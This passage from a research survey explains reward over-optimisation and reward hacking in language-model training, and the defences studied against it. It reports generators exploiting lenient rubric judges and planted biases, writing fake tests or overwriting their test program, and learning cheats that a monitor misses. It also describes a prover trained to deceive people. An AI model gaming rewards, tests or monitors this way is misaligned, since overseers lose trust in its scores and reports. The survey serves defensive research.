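All of these proxies were preference reward models. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, which have no separate reward model. Replacing preferences with a verifier does not remove over-optimisation, since the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained on correctness labels failed in a similar way.

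### Why training goes further than reranking

Reranking can only choose among answers that the starting generator already writes, but training can make a rare answer common. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an exploit, meaning something that earns a high score without deserving it, and outscores every answer without one. Best-of-16 would return the exploit for 1.6% of prompts. If a developer trains the generator to reproduce the winning answers, 1.6% of its answers will contain the exploit. A second round of best-of-16 and training raises the share to 23%, and a third to 98%. Reranking the original generator's answers would need 4,096 samples per prompt to reach 98%.

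The reward may look good throughout, as in the earlier example of answers that round too early. Moya and colleagues show that correctness falls whenever the share of accepted answers that are wrong grows enough to outweigh the gain from higher acceptance.

The verifier's error rate can also change as the generator improves. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) found that wrong outputs from stronger generators pass fixed checks more often. It recommends remeasuring a verifier's errors whenever the generator changes, which in reinforcement learning happens at every step.

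Training doesn't always amplify exploits, however. With a pass/fail verifier, a successful exploit gets the same score as a correct answer. The exact solution to the RLHF objective therefore raises the probability of every accepted answer to a prompt by the same factor. If a generator starts with 8% correct answers and 2% exploits on some prompt, exploits would make up a fifth of its accepted answers both before and after training.

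*Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) examines why real training departs from this solution. A generator uses the same parameters for every prompt, so learning to give an answer to one prompt changes how likely it is to give that answer to others. Each prompt on which the verifier accepts a particular wrong answer makes that answer more likely on all prompts, and each prompt on which the verifier rejects it makes it less likely. An exploit that works on most prompts should therefore spread, while one that works on only a few should fade.

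One experiment used a tiny model that multiplied single digits. For each of 64 prompts, the verifier accepted the correct answer and one wrong answer, so its false-positive rate was always the same. The experiment varied how many prompts shared the same wrong answer. Before training, these wrong answers made up about 13% of accepted answers. When every prompt had a different wrong answer, the share fell to 2.5% after training and the model reached 97% accuracy. When all prompts shared one wrong answer, the share rose to 16% and accuracy was 84%.

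The 16% has a standard error of 5 points, so it isn't clearly higher than the starting share. But with a larger learning rate, the share of exploits rose in all ten runs with a shared wrong answer, by 60 points on average. When each prompt had its own parameters, the number of prompts sharing a wrong answer made almost no difference. This is a toy setting with only 100 possible answers, but the results suggest that verifier errors that can be exploited on many prompts deserve the most attention.

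*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) compares the effects of different verifier errors by training a larger generator, with 4 billion parameters, against seven deliberately flawed verifiers while an exact verifier scores every answer. Errors that left the ranking of answers intact, including those of a language-model judge, did no harm. Verifiers that accepted too many answers caused damage. In every repeat of the experiment, training against one of them produced a lower true reward than training on the exact score, and another, built differently, did more harm.

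In the worst cases, the generator collapses and almost every answer is the same exploit. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) collects results from several studies. In one, 94% of a generator's outputs became a short phrase that introduces reasoning but contains none. In another, five of ten runs against a yes/no judge collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and settled there within about 170 steps. In a third, the generator could overwrite the program that tested its code. Only a few runs exploited this, but in those, exploits peaked at 80% to 90% of attempts. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curves might not hold once models could manipulate the score.

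### Exploiting a rubric judge

These collapses are easy to notice because the answers are plainly useless. Exploitation of a rubric judge can be much less obvious. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical prompts or 19,800 science prompts, each with its own rubric. GPT-4o-mini checked answers against the rubric in some runs, and a stronger model, GPT-OSS-120B, did so in others. Three reference judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, scored the results but never supplied the reward.

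Every 25 training steps, the researchers checked what the generator had just learned by listing the criteria that the training verifier now marked as met but had not at the previous checkpoint. They calculated what share of these new credits all three reference judges rejected, giving more weight to more important criteria. If the verifier credits ten new criteria of equal weight and the reference judges unanimously reject four, the rate is 40%. This measure is cautious because a credit that only two judges reject doesn't count as rejected.

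| Field | Training verifier | Agreement with reference judges before training | New credits that all three rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| Medicine | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Science | GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of all medical criteria. By the end, nearly two-thirds of the criteria it newly credited were rejected by every reference judge. Some of that difference is expected, since verdicts on borderline criteria are the most likely to change from one checkpoint to the next. But that doesn't explain why the rate kept rising with the weak verifier and stayed level with the strong one.

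The weak verifier's scores were still at or near their highest when training ended, so the problem could not be detected from them. It could be detected from the self-internalisation gap, a measure based on the generator's own probabilities, which indicated when real improvement had stopped. It was also visible in scores on HealthBench, which uses rubrics written by physicians. The HealthBench score with the weak verifier peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the score with the strong verifier was 0.316 at the end of training.

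The problem persisted when the researchers repeated the medical training against the weak verifier with larger generators of 14 billion and 32 billion parameters. The reference judges gave these models' answers higher scores, but the share of rejected new credits again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

### How rubric judges go wrong

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 credits that all three reference judges rejected. They had GPT-5.4 describe why the training verifier went wrong in each case, and grouped the descriptions into three kinds of mistake. The examples here are invented and based on the earlier rubric for a question about chest pain.

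| Mistake | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accepting part of a criterion that has several parts | 36.0% | The criterion asks for advice to seek emergency care and a reason. The answer gives only the advice. |
| Treating something implied as if the answer had stated it | 34.6% | The criterion asks for a statement that the pain could mean a heart attack. The answer only says to call an ambulance. |
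| Accepting something related but less precise | 29.4% | The criterion asks for a mention of pain spreading to the arm. The answer discusses chest pain in general. |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same for both and changed little during training. The generator produced more and more answers likely to cause ordinary, careless marking errors, and doesn't seem to have found a new exploit partway through. This kind of exploitation is harder to spot than the kind that relies on a meaningless phrase.

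The reference judges also make mistakes. The researchers compared several models' verdicts on a separate set of medical answers with those of human experts. On a combined accuracy measure, the three reference judges scored between 79.7 and 80.9, the strong verifier (GPT-OSS-120B) scored 80.2, and GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3. Because the strong verifier was as accurate as the judges by this measure, some of the 15% to 21% of new credits that the judges rejected may have been correct. The rise to 65% is harder to explain by the judges' mistakes, though each configuration had only one training run.

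### What the rubric leaves out

A verifier could apply a rubric perfectly and still reward worse answers if the rubric omits something important. To check for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical generator trained with the strong verifier to those from the original model. The three reference judges preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it.

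The judges without the rubric also rated separate qualities on a seven-point scale. After training, their ratings rose by 1.07 points for completeness but fell by 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness. The answers had become almost three times as long and contained more incorrect claims.

The decline probably happened because the rubrics mostly rewarded answers for what they contained. About 90% of the rubrics' total weight was on criteria that reward an answer for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a type of formatting. Less than 9% was on criteria that require an answer to be correct or to avoid a fault. It is easy to list what a good answer should mention, but very hard to list every way it could be misleading or bloated. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of correctness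 and fault criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%. The researchers didn't retrain with rebalanced rubrics, so they haven't shown that the imbalance caused the decline.

Overall quality, as rated without the rubric, fell less when the model was trained with a stronger verifier. In medicine, it fell by 2.26 points with the weak verifier and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31. Even with the strong verifier in science, the judges preferred the trained model's answers on only 37.6% of prompts.

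These results depend on the judging criteria. The judges had instructions to consider conciseness and relevance as well as completeness, and to pay special attention to factual correctness, so they were likely to penalise long answers. A patient might value completeness more, but few readers would welcome the additional factual errors the judges also reported. The rising HealthBench score doesn't contradict this result, because HealthBench also uses rubrics, and about three-quarters of their weight is for things an answer includes.

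### Planting biases in a judge

With an ordinary judge, researchers can't easily tell which bias a generator is exploiting or when it started. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CHERRL, a test environment that plants a known bias in the reward. One judge scores each answer against a rubric. A second judge checks for a particular irrelevant feature, and any answer that has it gets an extra 0.5 points. The researchers could track the rubric score and the bonus separately.

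Each training run gave Qwen3-4B a bonus for one of four features: certain words, phrases of blessing, praise of the answer itself, or a particular format. Each bonus was tested once on general instructions and once on medical questions. Exploitation counted as having begun when the bonus had clearly separated the two scores and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers, which happened in six of the eight runs.

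The table shows the step at which exploitation began and the generator's final score on a benchmark for the same kind of task. The benchmark is IFBench for instruction tasks and HealthBench for medical tasks. The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. A value below 1 means the feature was more common in bad answers.

| Training prompts | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began | Benchmark score |
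|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Certain words | 1.09 | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| Medical | Blessings | 1.02 | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Medical | Certain words | 0.91 | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Medical | Self-praise | 0.57 | Step 460 | 36.1 |

Training without a planted bias raised the instruction score from 31.7 to 33.3 and the medical score from 42.8 to 47.4. Every run with a planted bias ended with a lower score than the unbiased run on the same task. All three biased instruction runs, and the medical run that rewarded self-praise, also scored below the untrained model.

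Exploitation began early when the feature was about as common in good answers as in bad ones. Ordinary training doesn't discourage such a feature, so the bonus can take effect quickly. Self-praise was more common in bad answers, so the rest of the reward initially discouraged it. The generator eventually exploited it anyway, and it did the most damage on both benchmarks. A run that shows no exploitation for 400 steps may therefore still develop it later.

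Once exploitation began, the rewarded feature spread quickly in every run except the one that rewarded a format, probably because the format was difficult to produce. When the researchers asked the untrained model for each feature, it produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time. They suggest that two runs showed no exploitation because the rewarded behaviour was so rare for that kind of prompt that the generator would have needed more training to find it.

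General chat benchmarks didn't always show the damage. The generator that learned to praise itself on instruction prompts scored 10.5 on Arena-Hard, compared with 8.5 for the generator trained on the same prompts without a bias. Wang and colleagues suggest Arena-Hard's judge, a language model, may share some of the preferences the generator learned to exploit.

CHERRL tests one small generator and one bias at a time, with a bonus that the researchers chose. Bonuses of 0.3 and 1.0 gave the same relationship between the odds ratio and the time of onset. Real judges have many weaker biases at once, and the environment doesn't show which of them a generator would find.

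### Predicting which flaw comes first

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tried to predict this for flaws that judges already have. Some language-model judges accept certain kinds of empty answer, such as bare punctuation, an unsupported claim to be correct, or text posing as a message to the judge. But training can only reinforce such an answer if the generator writes it and the judge accepts it. Lyu and colleagues therefore multiply the two rates to get an exposure score:

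exposure = answers per training step × share that show the flaw × share of those that the judge accepts.

With 256 answers per step, a flaw that appears in 4% of answers and passes the judge 30% of the time has an exposure of 3.1 rewarded answers per step. Another that appears in 1% of answers and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of 2.3. The judge is three times as likely to pass an answer with the second flaw, but the exposure score predicts that the generator will exploit the first one sooner.

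The researchers trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on maths problems, using seven judges that compared its answers with reference answers. The original model almost never wrote flawed answers of this kind, with only 19 of about 175,000 responses belonging to any of the 14 classes they studied. They therefore added examples of each class, in different amounts, to a round of fine-tuning before reinforcement learning.

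The generator exploited flaws in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the first flaw it exploited was the one with the highest exposure. That flaw was also the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the generator wrote most often in only two. In another six runs, the researchers added only two classes of flaw, chosen so that the prediction based on exposure differed from one of the simpler predictions. The prediction based on exposure was correct in all six.

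Doubling exposure also roughly halved the number of steps before exploitation began, perhaps because the generator needed a few hundred rewarded examples to learn to exploit a flaw. The judge's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of exploitation. One judge was 97.9% accurate on standard tests, yet the generator exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The generator exploited the model that judge was fine-tuned from, which was 93.3% accurate, in only one of three runs.

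Exploitation happened only on hard problems, which the untrained model had solved once or twice in eight attempts. GRPO helps explain this because it scores each answer relative to the others in its group. On hard problems, the vulnerable judges initially accepted about 20% of all answers, so an accepted answer got an advantage of nearly 2. On easy problems they accepted about 65%, and the advantage was about 0.7. Training also discourages a flaw, on average, unless answers containing it pass more often than the others in their group. A flaw that passes 50% of the time is therefore reinforced on hard problems and discouraged on easy ones.

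The main weakness of this evidence is that the researchers planted the flaws in the generator. In the main runs, planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data, and three control runs without them showed no exploitation. The two-flaw runs used a more realistic 3% to 3.8%. Generators can also find exploits without planted examples, as in the collapses against a yes/no judge and in the experiments by Mahmoud and colleagues. But the exposure score covers only flaws that someone has thought to measure, and a larger model may find others.

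Exposure also predicts little about what happens after the first exploit. Even after one flaw appears in most of the generator's answers, another that the judge accepts more often can replace it. This happened in three of the four two-flaw runs in which the generator first exploited the flaw with the lower acceptance rate. In two other runs, the researchers blocked the flaw that the generator had exploited first and trained again from the same starting point. The generator then exploited a different flaw, 10 steps later than before in one run and 20 steps later in the other.

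## Ways to limit over-optimisation

Developers need defences that don't depend on knowing all of a judge's flaws. The oldest of these limits how far training goes.

### Staying close to the starting model

The KL penalty has to be strong to prevent over-optimisation on its own. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained generators on single reward models that had learned from noisy labels. Over-optimisation disappeared only when the penalty's weight reached 0.2, and the generators then improved much less. Mahmoud and colleagues used a weight of 0.01 in all their main runs, and their generators still exploited the rubric judge.

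Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that a KL penalty also does not correct the verifier's mistakes. The penalty holds back a real improvement as much as an exploit that moves the generator equally far.

### Stopping early

A developer can instead stop training before quality falls, but needs to know when that will happen. A fixed number of steps won't work, because exploitation began anywhere between step 68 and step 478 in Wang and colleagues' CHERRL runs. The training score doesn't help either, because it stayed near its peak until the end of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs.

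Their self-internalisation gap gives a stopping signal without an outside judge. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric into the generator's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 prompts. They then calculate the probability of each answer under the same generator, once with the rubric in the instructions and once without it:

gap = average of (log-probability per token without the rubric − log-probability per token with the rubric).

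Suppose the tokens in these answers have a typical probability of 0.50 with the rubric and 0.40 without it. The gap in log probability is ln 0.40 − ln 0.50 = −0.22. If training raises the probability without the rubric to 0.46, the gap shrinks to −0.08, and the generator writes more like it would if it could see the rubric.

This is a useful target because the generator writes much better answers when given the rubric. Even before training, its medical answers written with the rubric scored 0.75 with the reference judges, higher than any trained version scored without it. During training against the weak verifier, the score with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83, so the target didn't deteriorate.

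Within each run, the gap's correlation with the reference judges' scores was between 0.91 and 0.97. Two measures that both rise for most of a run will correlate strongly anyway, so the timing of their peaks is better evidence. The peaks were never more than 100 steps apart. In medical training against the weak verifier, both measures peaked at step 250 for the 7-billion-parameter generator and at step 200 for the 14-billion-parameter one. For the 32-billion-parameter generator, the gap peaked at step 325 and the judges' scores at step 400.

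In these three runs, stopping at the gap's peak would have left the reference score at most 0.13% below its best, while stopping at the training score's peak would have left it 0.45% to 1.81% below. By this measure, stopping late did little harm. The loss on HealthBench was larger, at a quarter of the gain.

However, the gap doesn't measure anything the rubric leaves out. With the strong verifier, the gap kept improving until the last checkpoint, so a developer relying on it would have let those runs continue even though judges who didn't use the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers.

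### Scoring with several verifiers

Another defence is to use several verifiers and give a high reward only when they agree. Coste and colleagues tested two cautious ways of combining scores. One takes the minimum, and the other subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean, which lowers the reward when the scorers disagree. The table shows the results of both methods for three invented answers, using a multiple of 0.5.

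| Answer | Scores from three verifiers | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.65, 0.60, 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Fools one verifier | 0.95, 0.70, 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.25 | 0.59 |
| Fools all three | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.85 |

The mean ranks the second answer above the good one, and both cautious scores reverse that order. All three methods put the third answer first.

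Like Gao and colleagues, Coste and colleagues used a large reward model in place of human judgement. They trained five small reward models, which differed only in their random seeds, on its choices, and in some experiments they reversed a quarter of the labels. With best-of-N, neither cautious method over-optimised even at 12,500 samples, whereas the plain mean did when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious methods only reduced over-optimisation, but adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it without a notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a weight 20 times as large.

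Eisenstein and colleagues reported less encouraging results. They used mostly human preference data and compared two kinds of ensemble, each with five reward models. The members of the first kind shared a pretrained model and differed only in fine-tuning, while those of the second were also pretrained separately from different random seeds. A larger reward model compared the best-of-N summaries with those from ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The best-of-N summaries won 85.3% of the time when selected using a single reward model, 87.3% using the first kind of ensemble and 90% using the second. Taking the minimum score generally worked worse than other ways of combining scores, and the plain mean was usually the best or close to it.

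The ensembles also failed to stop five kinds of reward hacking. For example, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected assistant answers in the preference data were in list form. After reinforcement learning with the ensemble, about 50% of answers were. Summaries from models trained for quality doubled in length and copied more from the original post. Summaries from models trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers. Every member of the ensemble rewarded these changes, so there was no disagreement to penalise.

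Later work mostly supports this view. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that different ways of combining reward models performed similarly, and suggests choosing between them by how much compute they need. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) warns that all members of an ensemble may make the same errors on answers unlike their training data. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that ensembling removes independent errors, but that if the members share a bias, the generator converges on the policy that is best for the biased average.

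Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, calculate how much correlated errors matter when a developer picks the best of K answers. If v is the variance of the ensemble's error and the errors have roughly normal tails, the average loss of quality compared with the best available answer is at most

2 × sqrt(2 × v × log K).

If each judge's error has a variance of 1, the bound for the best of 32 answers is 5.3 with one judge and 2.4 with five judges whose errors are independent. A correlation of 0.5 between the five judges' errors raises v to 0.6 and the bound to 4.1, which removes most of the benefit of using more judges.

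They also prove that judges' scores can't reveal an error that all the judges share. If every judge overrates long answers by 0.3, the scores are the same as if long answers were 0.3 better and the judges scored them correctly. Agreement between the judges is therefore not evidence that they are right, and the developer needs an outside measure of quality.

One test used five judges and 120 school maths problems, with 32 answers per problem. At least one answer was correct for 44 of the problems. Selecting by the judges' mean score gave a correct answer for 12 problems, compared with 13 for the minimum, 13 for the variance penalty and 9 for the best single judge. No method was reliably better than the mean, although five judges did slightly better than one on average. The test was hard because the generator was very weak.

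These experiments mostly concern reward models, but a panel of rubric judges can also share weaknesses that come from the rubric. In the study by Mahmoud and colleagues, all three reference judges favoured the trained generator's longer, less accurate answers when they used the same rubric, so taking the minimum of their scores would not have fixed the problem.

### Changing the verifier during training

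The longer a generator trains against a fixed verifier, the more chances it has to exploit the verifier's flaws, so some developers update the verifier during training. With rubrics, this can mean adding a criterion for each new fault, since a rubric written in advance can miss faults that only appear later. Viswanathan and colleagues did this by hand when they added a universal criterion against evasive answers. Mahmoud and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Rezaei and colleagues that adds criteria automatically by comparing pairs of answers during training. Either way, a fault has to be noticed before a criterion can be added for it. Mahmoud and colleagues leave to future work whether updated rubrics would have prevented the decline they found.

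A developer can also retrain a preference reward model on comparisons of the generator's latest answers. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* studied several rounds of this and found that the most robust method was to train each new reward model on the data from all rounds so far and restart the generator from its supervised version each round. Restarting removes any exploits the generator has learned, but it also discards real progress that the next round has to recover.

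Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, trained a generator to look for the verifier's weaknesses. They used school maths problems with known answers and gave the generator two roles. In both roles it earned reward for convincing the verifier, but the helpful prover had to do so with correct solutions and the sneaky prover with subtly wrong ones. The researchers then trained the verifier on these solutions and repeated the process.

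Verifiers from later rounds were better at picking out the helpful prover's correct solutions. The two provers shared parameters, which might have made the sneaky one easier to catch, so the researchers also tested the verifiers against separately trained sneaky provers. Finally, they asked people to check solutions under time pressure. Over successive rounds, people judged the helpful prover's solutions more accurately but the sneaky prover's less accurately. The method therefore also trains a model to deceive people. The method needs known answers to tell which solutions are wrong, so it would be hard to apply to open-ended questions.

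Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a critic to argue against the generator in front of a fixed judge. The generator was a Gemini 2.5 Flash model, and the judge was the weaker Flash Lite. On maths problems, a generator trained without a critic quickly learned to exploit the judge. With the critic, the judge remained reliable throughout training, and the generator reached a higher peak accuracy and held it for many steps. But without limits on the generator and critic, the critic may learn to mislead the judge instead of pointing out real errors.

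### Repairing a judge before training

A developer can find some of a judge's flaws before training and use Lyu and colleagues' exposure score to decide which to repair first. They calculated the score by testing each judge on 471 problems and sampling 4,000 answers from the starting generator, about 5% of the number sampled in one training run.

Four runs tested such repairs by adding a rule that rejected one kind of flawed answer. In two runs, the rule blocked the flaw that the judge accepted most often. The generator had exploited a different flaw first before the rule was added, and it still exploited that flaw first afterwards. Only blocking the flaw with the highest exposure made the generator switch to another.

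A developer would therefore have to repair every flaw with substantial exposure. In the main runs, the generator never exploited a flaw that would initially have produced fewer than 1.9 rewarded answers per step. But 1.9 isn't a safe limit, because the flaws that became dominant late in three of the two-flaw runs started at only 0.9 to 1.5 per step.

Choosing a different judge may work better than repairing a bad one. One 35-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted a lone opening brace as the correct answer on 84.7% of problems. A newer 27-billion-parameter model accepted one of the tested flaws on 1.5% of problems and each of the others on at most 0.4%. A specialised judge with only half a billion parameters accepted each flaw on at most 0.4% of problems, and no generator exploited it.

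### Removing what the generator learns from hacks

Many developers use a monitor, such as a keyword rule or a language model, to flag reward hacking during training. However, penalising flagged answers also rewards the generator for hacking in ways that the monitor can't detect.

In a simple example from *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (Ward, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a small model answers questions such as "What color is a banana?" and earns 1 point for a correct answer. A flaw in the reward adds 0.1 for each use of "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". A monitor flags all of these words except "indeed". When the researchers penalised flagged answers, the model learned to say "indeed" all the time.

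An alternative called GRAFT leaves the reward alone and controls where the model stores what it learns. It freezes the original model and adds two small sets of parameters, one to keep and one to discard. Answers that the monitor doesn't flag update both sets, while flagged answers update only the set to be discarded, with twice the usual strength. After training, the developer deletes that set. Because the monitor doesn't affect the reward, hacks that it misses receive no more reward than hacks that it catches.

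Switching off the disposable set for part of training teaches the model to work without it too. Ideally, the tasks in that part offer no opportunity to hack.

The main experiment used Qwen3-8B and a number puzzle. The model had to combine given numbers to reach a target value, then return a program with its solution and another program to test it. It could cheat by returning a test that always passes, by removing the rule that each number may be used only once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor caught only the first kind.

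With no defence, the model learned to cheat on most puzzles. With a penalty, it stopped using fake tests but removed the rule on about 26% of puzzles. A developer who trusted the monitor would have thought this model was honest. With GRAFT, the model used fake tests on up to 38% of puzzles during training. After the researchers deleted the disposable parameters, all kinds of cheating fell almost to zero. On a version of the task where cheating was impossible, the share of puzzles the model solved was about 16 percentage points higher than before training.

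Deleting one set doesn't by itself explain GRAFT's success, because when both sets learned from every answer, the model still cheated on about 22% of puzzles after the deletion. One likely reason is that the model was already earning full reward from fake tests, so it had little to gain from discovering the other two kinds of cheating. But in some of the smaller experiments, the model used undetected hacks throughout training, and GRAFT still suppressed them. Ward and colleagues have only weak evidence about why it worked in those cases.

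They also compared GRAFT with inoculation prompting (Wichers, Ebtekar et al., 2025). This method explicitly asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts and removes the request afterwards, so the model is less likely to learn to misbehave unprompted. On the puzzles, inoculation prompting reduced cheating but didn't eliminate it. In a variant where only half of the prompts allowed cheating, the two methods did equally well.

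GRAFT often reduces performance on the intended task. Useful skills can end up in the parameters that the developer deletes. The model may also hack so consistently during training that it never produces an honest answer to learn from. The method fails if what the model learns from detected hacks has too little in common with the hacks that the monitor misses.

The evidence is still limited to small models and simple monitors. The largest model in the reinforcement learning experiments had 8 billion parameters, and none of the monitors in those experiments was a language model. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks on which penalties fail, so the results don't show how often developers would need GRAFT. They also tried supervised fine-tuning with a 32-billion-parameter model. When told to cheat, the model trained with GRAFT never did, while a model trained on perfectly filtered data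 cheated on about 30% of tasks. Without that instruction, models trained with most of the methods cheated at similarly low rates. Each result came from one training run and 99 tasks.

### Human comparisons as an outside check

Most of these defences depend on a verifier, a rubric or a monitor. A developer can also check the result with human comparisons that are not used in training. People would see answers to the same prompts from the original and the trained generator, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one.

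Such a check needs far fewer comparisons than training a reward model, which often takes tens of thousands. In medicine, the judges without a rubric preferred the original model's answers on 78% of prompts. Suppose careful people would prefer them at the same rate, but mistakes reverse a quarter of their recorded choices. The original would then win 64% of recorded comparisons, and about 50 comparisons would put the expected result two standard errors from a tie. If people's true preference rate were 62%, the original would win 56% of recorded comparisons, and the check would need about 270. The comparisons could be expensive, since medical answers need expert readers. A formal guarantee would need many more. Afrin and Shihab estimate that a useful bound on their judges' errors would take about 100,000 pairs of answers.

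The problems that experts can reveal depend on the question they are asked. Mahmoud and colleagues had about 3,200 expert verdicts in each field on whether answers met individual criteria. Such verdicts can show that a verifier misapplies the rubric, but not that the rubric omits something important. Asking experts which answer is better can reveal both problems.

Some evidence suggests that an independent evaluator catches reward hacking that a related one misses. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their generators with both a reward model trained on the same preferences as the training reward and a language model that had not been trained on that data. The language model detected more reward hacking. They also describe an experiment by Bai and colleagues, who split their human comparisons in two and trained a reward model on each half. One model supplied the reward and the other measured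 the result, and their scores diverged as the generator moved away from its starting point. A developer can run this check at every step without collecting new human comparisons, but two models built in the same way may share errors.

None of these studies tested whether regular human comparisons would have caught a rubric judge's failures, and people could well miss some of them. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers liked longer answers and missed errors, so people making quick comparisons might have preferred the longer, less accurate medical answers. They would need enough time and expertise to check the facts.
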